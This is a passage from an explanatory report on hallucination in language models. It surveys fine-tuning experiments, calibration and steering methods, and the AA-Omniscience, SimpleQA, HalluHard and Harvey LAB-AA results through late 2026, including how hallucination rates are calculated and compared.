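Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training on new facts might teach the model to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer, the model might run out of storage, or the new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To compare these explanations, they trained the model on invented places and their countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

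The model learned every invented fact in both cases. A million name-like places reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million random codes reduced it by no more than 4. The first two explanations don't predict this difference, because the amount of new information and the reward for answering were the same. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by fragments of random codes. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities before fine-tuning.

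| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a key (its internal representation) and each answer has a direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of an answer y for Milan by

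change = η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the direction for answer y, ū is the average direction under the model's current prediction, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys overlap, training on the fact about Bergadena also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. The total risk to an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, and falls with the correct answer's original margin over the alternatives.

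This accounts for the order in the table, but not for the size of the effects. At a similarity of 0.45, a million random codes have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like facts have a total of at most 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect, yet they did more damage. Kaplan and colleagues say their account is qualitative and predicts only orderings. The raw similarity scores are also probably a poor measure of the overlap that matters.

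#### Effects on instruction-following

They also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. They then used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge how often the resulting replies were preferable on a standard test of instruction-following.

| Training | Preferred replies | Accuracy on known facts | Change in accuracy from the start |
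|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Self-distillation did best on instructions and improved factual accuracy. Training only the attention layers scored about three points lower on instructions than ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit is smaller than in the controlled experiment because ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its starting level. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a fall of 7.4 points, which they measure from the highest accuracy in any run. They judged replies after the fourth pass through the data but tested the facts at the end of training, so the same model may not have achieved both of a method's scores.

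In these tests, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to answer correctly. The results therefore show how to stop a model from losing knowledge, but not whether it abstains when asked about things it never knew. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might still train a model to guess confidently on unfamiliar questions, even though that cannot explain why it loses knowledge it already had.

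### The base model as a reference for confidence

A developer can also leave the post-trained model's answers alone and correct only its confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo et al., 2025) proposes a method for this called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which chooses a temperature that aligns the post-trained model's confidence with the base model's. The method needs a set of questions but not their correct answers.

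Simple matching fails when the two models give different answers. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 questions, where the base model is 80 per cent confident and both are right 80 per cent of the time. On the other 20, the base model is 30 per cent confident and right that often, while the post-trained model's different answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Matching average confidence over all 100 questions sets the post-trained model's confidence at 70 per cent, but it is right on 76 per cent, so it becomes underconfident. The base model's low confidence in its own answer is weak evidence about whether a different answer is right. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. In their tests, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 15 percentage points. It also improved GPT-4o's calibration, with an open base model as the reference.

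The method does not make the model worse at following instructions, because a temperature does not change which answer is most probable. For the same reason, it makes the answers more truthful only if the product uses the corrected confidence to warn users or withhold answers. The method also assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions where the two models agree. A base model that is calibrated over all questions may be underconfident on those, since agreement from a second, better model is some evidence that the answer is right.

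How well this works depends on the quality of the reference, and the base models that Tan and colleagues tested gave reliable scores only on trivia. A base model can also share its successor's errors. Hu and colleagues attribute mistakes like the one about the car wash to associations common in the pre-training text, such as that between short distances and walking. If they are right, staying close to the base model would preserve such mistakes. Their theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not affect which association determines the answer, and that is most of what they set out to explain.

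### Steering the model from inside

The remaining proposal changes neither the weights nor the final probabilities, but the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers look for a direction v in that activity that separates true statements from false ones, then add some of it at each step:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state and α sets the strength of the push. Li, Patel and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), using a few hundred labelled examples and changing only a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

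The gain came with some loss of helpfulness, and α had to be set to balance the two. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so a large enough α can raise the score by making the model less informative. The experiment also shows that a model can contain information about truth that its answers don't reflect. But the direction was derived from a set of common misconceptions, which is a narrow basis for representing truth in general.

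In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a direction for hallucination by comparing a model's activity when a prompt encouraged it to invent facts with its activity when a prompt discouraged this. Subtracting the direction while the model wrote reduced invention, but subtracting it strongly also lowered scores on the MMLU exam. Adding the direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. The training data then move the model less towards inventing facts, and its general abilities suffer less. As with attention-only training, a developer has to do this before the model is finished, and a user cannot switch it on for a single question.

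A constant push is also the same whatever the user asks for. The direction that discourages an invented birthday could make the novelist's chapter worse, because the model is inventing facts in both cases and only the instruction makes the chapter's inventions legitimate. Park and colleagues, whose 2025 work Hu and colleagues cite, instead shift internal states to make truthful and hallucinated text easier to separate. A developer could use a detector built this way to attach a warning to a doubtful answer but not to the novelist's chapter, provided there is another way to identify the chapter as fiction.

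## How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for models released in 2026 range from 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent, partly because evaluators calculate them differently. They may divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, by the questions a model attempted, or by the questions it failed to answer correctly.

The best-known current test, AA-Omniscience, uses the last of these. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues wrote in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that they wanted to measure both how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know enough. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or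 not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The hallucination rate covers only the 43 per cent of questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 86 per cent of those wrongly, which is 37 per cent of the whole test, and left about 6 per cent of the test unanswered or partly answered.

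| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| Questions answered right or wrong | 37 / 94 | 39% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 37 / 43 | 86% |

OpenAI's own hallucination rates for SimpleQA are wrong answers as a share of all questions. A list compiled by Anand gives GPT-4.5 an accuracy of 62.5 per cent and a hallucination rate of 37.1 per cent, which together account for nearly every question. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not answer correctly, which would put GPT-4.5's rate at 99 per cent. GPT-4.5's "37 per cent" and GPT-5.5's "86 per cent" therefore describe the same share of wrong answers among all questions, though on different tests.

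Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting one point per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, above which answering raises a model's expected score. GPT-5.5 scored about 20.

### Figures from late 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

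The table combines early December results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with results on the original version. Some entries, such as the share of wrong answers, are calculated from the others.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
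| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at most 65% | at most 4% | 4% | at most 64 |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent, because Artificial Analysis rounds the accuracy and net score used to calculate it. The limits for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon come from the rankings. Claude models held the top three places for accuracy on the original version of the benchmark, where the third scored 65 per cent. They also hold the top three places for net score on the new version, where the third scores 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and a net score of 64 or less can have answered at most about 65 per cent of the questions correctly.

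Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4 per cent (4.2 per cent in some reports) therefore belongs to version 1.1, and is a share of only the questions the model did not get right. At 65 per cent accuracy, its wrong answers would make up 1.4 per cent of all questions. The 4 per cent rate is for Carbon's medium reasoning setting. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the same rate at its high setting.

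The Claude figures are for a system of several models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic redirects it to another model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with this redirection switched on. The substitutes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, produced about 4 per cent of the output across all of Artificial Analysis's tests.

### Knowing more or guessing less

Models have improved a great deal on this test in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched it, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude Opus 4.1. Only three models scored above zero, and the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed a best score of 44 on the original version.

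Much of the gain in the top scores came from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with a score of 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead mainly to higher accuracy. The company also finds that accuracy is strongly related to size among models whose parameters are public. This is expected if arbitrary facts take up memory, as the theoretical work on storage assumes.

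These models have not become more likely to abstain as their knowledge has grown. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI models ranked where they did mainly because of their accuracy. Newer Claude models have since tended to guess more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50 per cent.

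Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 more wrong ones. Its net score did not change, because a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one. Fable 5.1 seems to have answered a few more of the questions it was unsure about and gotten half of them right. Anyone who minds a wrong answer more than they value a right one would have been better off with Fable 5.

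Fable 5.2 appears to have improved on both counts. The new version of the test is harder for most models, yet Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and only about 12 per cent wrongly. But it still gave wrong answers to more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. So the most knowledgeable model on this test still guesses, and it gives fewer false answers mainly because it has fewer questions left to guess on.

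By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon left at least a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, and almost never gave a wrong answer to the rest. In the SimpleQA tests described earlier, its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything and was wrong 28 per cent of the time. The questions are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Google made the model more willing to abstain. Google recommends Carbon for its "hardest long-horizon projects and deep research", according to a slide that Willison reproduces, so it did not give up capability to make this change.

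Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and 8 to 11 more wrong ones. With a penalty of one point per error, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence threshold, it would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 27 per cent of the questions right. Artificial Analysis did not ask the models to meet a 90 per cent threshold, so these results are not evidence that Fable 5.2 would ignore one.

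A model that knows nothing can also easily get a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the original version, 1 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, after the two Gemini models. Neither result is strong evidence of reliability. Readers also can't tell from the published rate how many of a model's abstentions were unnecessary.

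The rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one on which it currently abstains. It would make no more false statements than before, but its rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57 to 60 per cent. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent, so Fable 5.2 would gain 0.10 points for the extra knowledge and lose 0.14 for the higher rate. The share of all questions answered wrongly would not change, so it seems the better figure to quote alongside accuracy.

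Neither figure measures calibration. The four grades have no category for a hedged answer, so a wrong date offered as a guess presumably counts the same as one stated as fact. The company does collect some of the data needed to measure calibration when it runs HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt asks for a confidence score with every answer, but the company reports only accuracy.

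### What search adds

AA-Omniscience measures memory, whereas many people use chatbots that can look things up. A search can supply a fact the model never learned, but the model can also choose a bad source, misread it or cite it for a claim the source doesn't support.

Even when an AI-generated answer is correct, the page it links to may not support it. In April 2026 the *New York Times* published results on Google's AI-generated answers, which mabeledo, a commenter on a Lemmy forum, quotes. The linked websites did not fully support 37 per cent of the correct answers in October and 56 per cent in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. These answers were true, so they are not hallucinations in the sense used here, but readers who followed the links would often have been unable to tell whether the answers were correct.

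*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Models have to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge retrieves the cited material, including full PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim. The strongest combination in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30 per cent. That model is now about a year old, and the test counts unsupported claims, some of which may be true. Even so, the result suggests that search alone does not solve the problem in the fields where people most need citations.

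### From short questions to long answers

Error rates for long answers usually measure the share of separate claims that are wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published these rates for seven of its models without browsing. They ranged from 0.8 to 5.9 per cent on questions about concepts, from 1.1 to 9.6 per cent on questions about particular objects, and from 3.7 to 37.7 per cent on FActScore, which asks for biographies.

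These rates are much lower than those for short questions, but that does not mean that models are more reliable when they write at length. A short question asks for a specific fact, and the questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard. In a long answer, the model largely decides what to mention, so it can include familiar facts and leave out doubtful ones. Biographies of obscure people leave less room for this, which may be why their rates are so much higher.

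Even when the error rate per claim is low, most answers can contain an error. At 3.7 per cent, the lowest rate in the biography results, a biography with 30 claims would contain 1.1 false ones on average. If errors were independent, only 32 per cent of such biographies would be error-free (0.963³⁰). Errors probably cluster in the biographies of little-known people, which would leave more of the others error-free. At the highest rate, 37.7 per cent, an average of 11 of the 30 claims would be false.

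A lawyer who wants to know how likely a ten-page memo is to contain an invented case needs a hallucination rate per document, rather than per claim or per short question. Artificial Analysis now scores one of its tests, Harvey LAB-AA, this way. The test has 120 legal tasks, such as writing memos and summarising depositions, and three judges check each piece of work against the source documents. Under the current rules, a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. This standard is much stricter than a percentage of claims and closer to how a client would see the work.

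### Measuring a rate near zero

As models make fewer errors, the errors in the tests matter more. A language model wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions from academic and industry sources, and the company later corrected some of them. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference answers in version 1.1 were still wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on 30 of the 3,000. Its accuracy would be 99 per cent, but its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent, because that rate is the share of responses not marked correct that are marked incorrect, which here would be all 30.

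Grading adds more noise, because another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges each answer against the reference. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 65 per cent, its rate of 4 per cent amounts to about 42 wrong answers. A grader that marked 1 per cent of the model's right answers as incorrect would produce about 20 of these, nearly half the total. Marking wrong answers as correct would hide real errors. When the rate is this low, it may depend as much on the grader's mistakes as on the model's.

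Published tables can also be wrong. In March 2026, a page from Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.1 with a hallucination rate of 0 per cent. If the model had given no wrong answers, its net score of 4.8 would mean that it had answered fewer than 5 per cent of the questions correctly. But the company had described the leading models at launch as right only marginally more often than wrong, so the zero is more likely a missing value. A smaller discrepancy affects Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis gave a net score of 40 in June, although the accuracy and hallucination rate it published in September imply 43.

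Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, would make models look better than they are. Artificial Analysis checks for it by comparing results on its published and unpublished questions. Across 86 models, the average net score on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. That is reassuring, but the company made the comparison when it launched the new version of the test, before most developers could have trained on the published questions.

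Even a perfect score on a test of a few thousand questions would not confirm the strongest claims about accuracy. A model that answers one question in a thousand wrongly has a 5 per cent chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A perfect score on 3,000 questions would therefore be reasonable evidence for an error rate below one in a thousand on similar questions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million questions, all answered correctly, and the reference answers and grading would have to be more reliable than the model.
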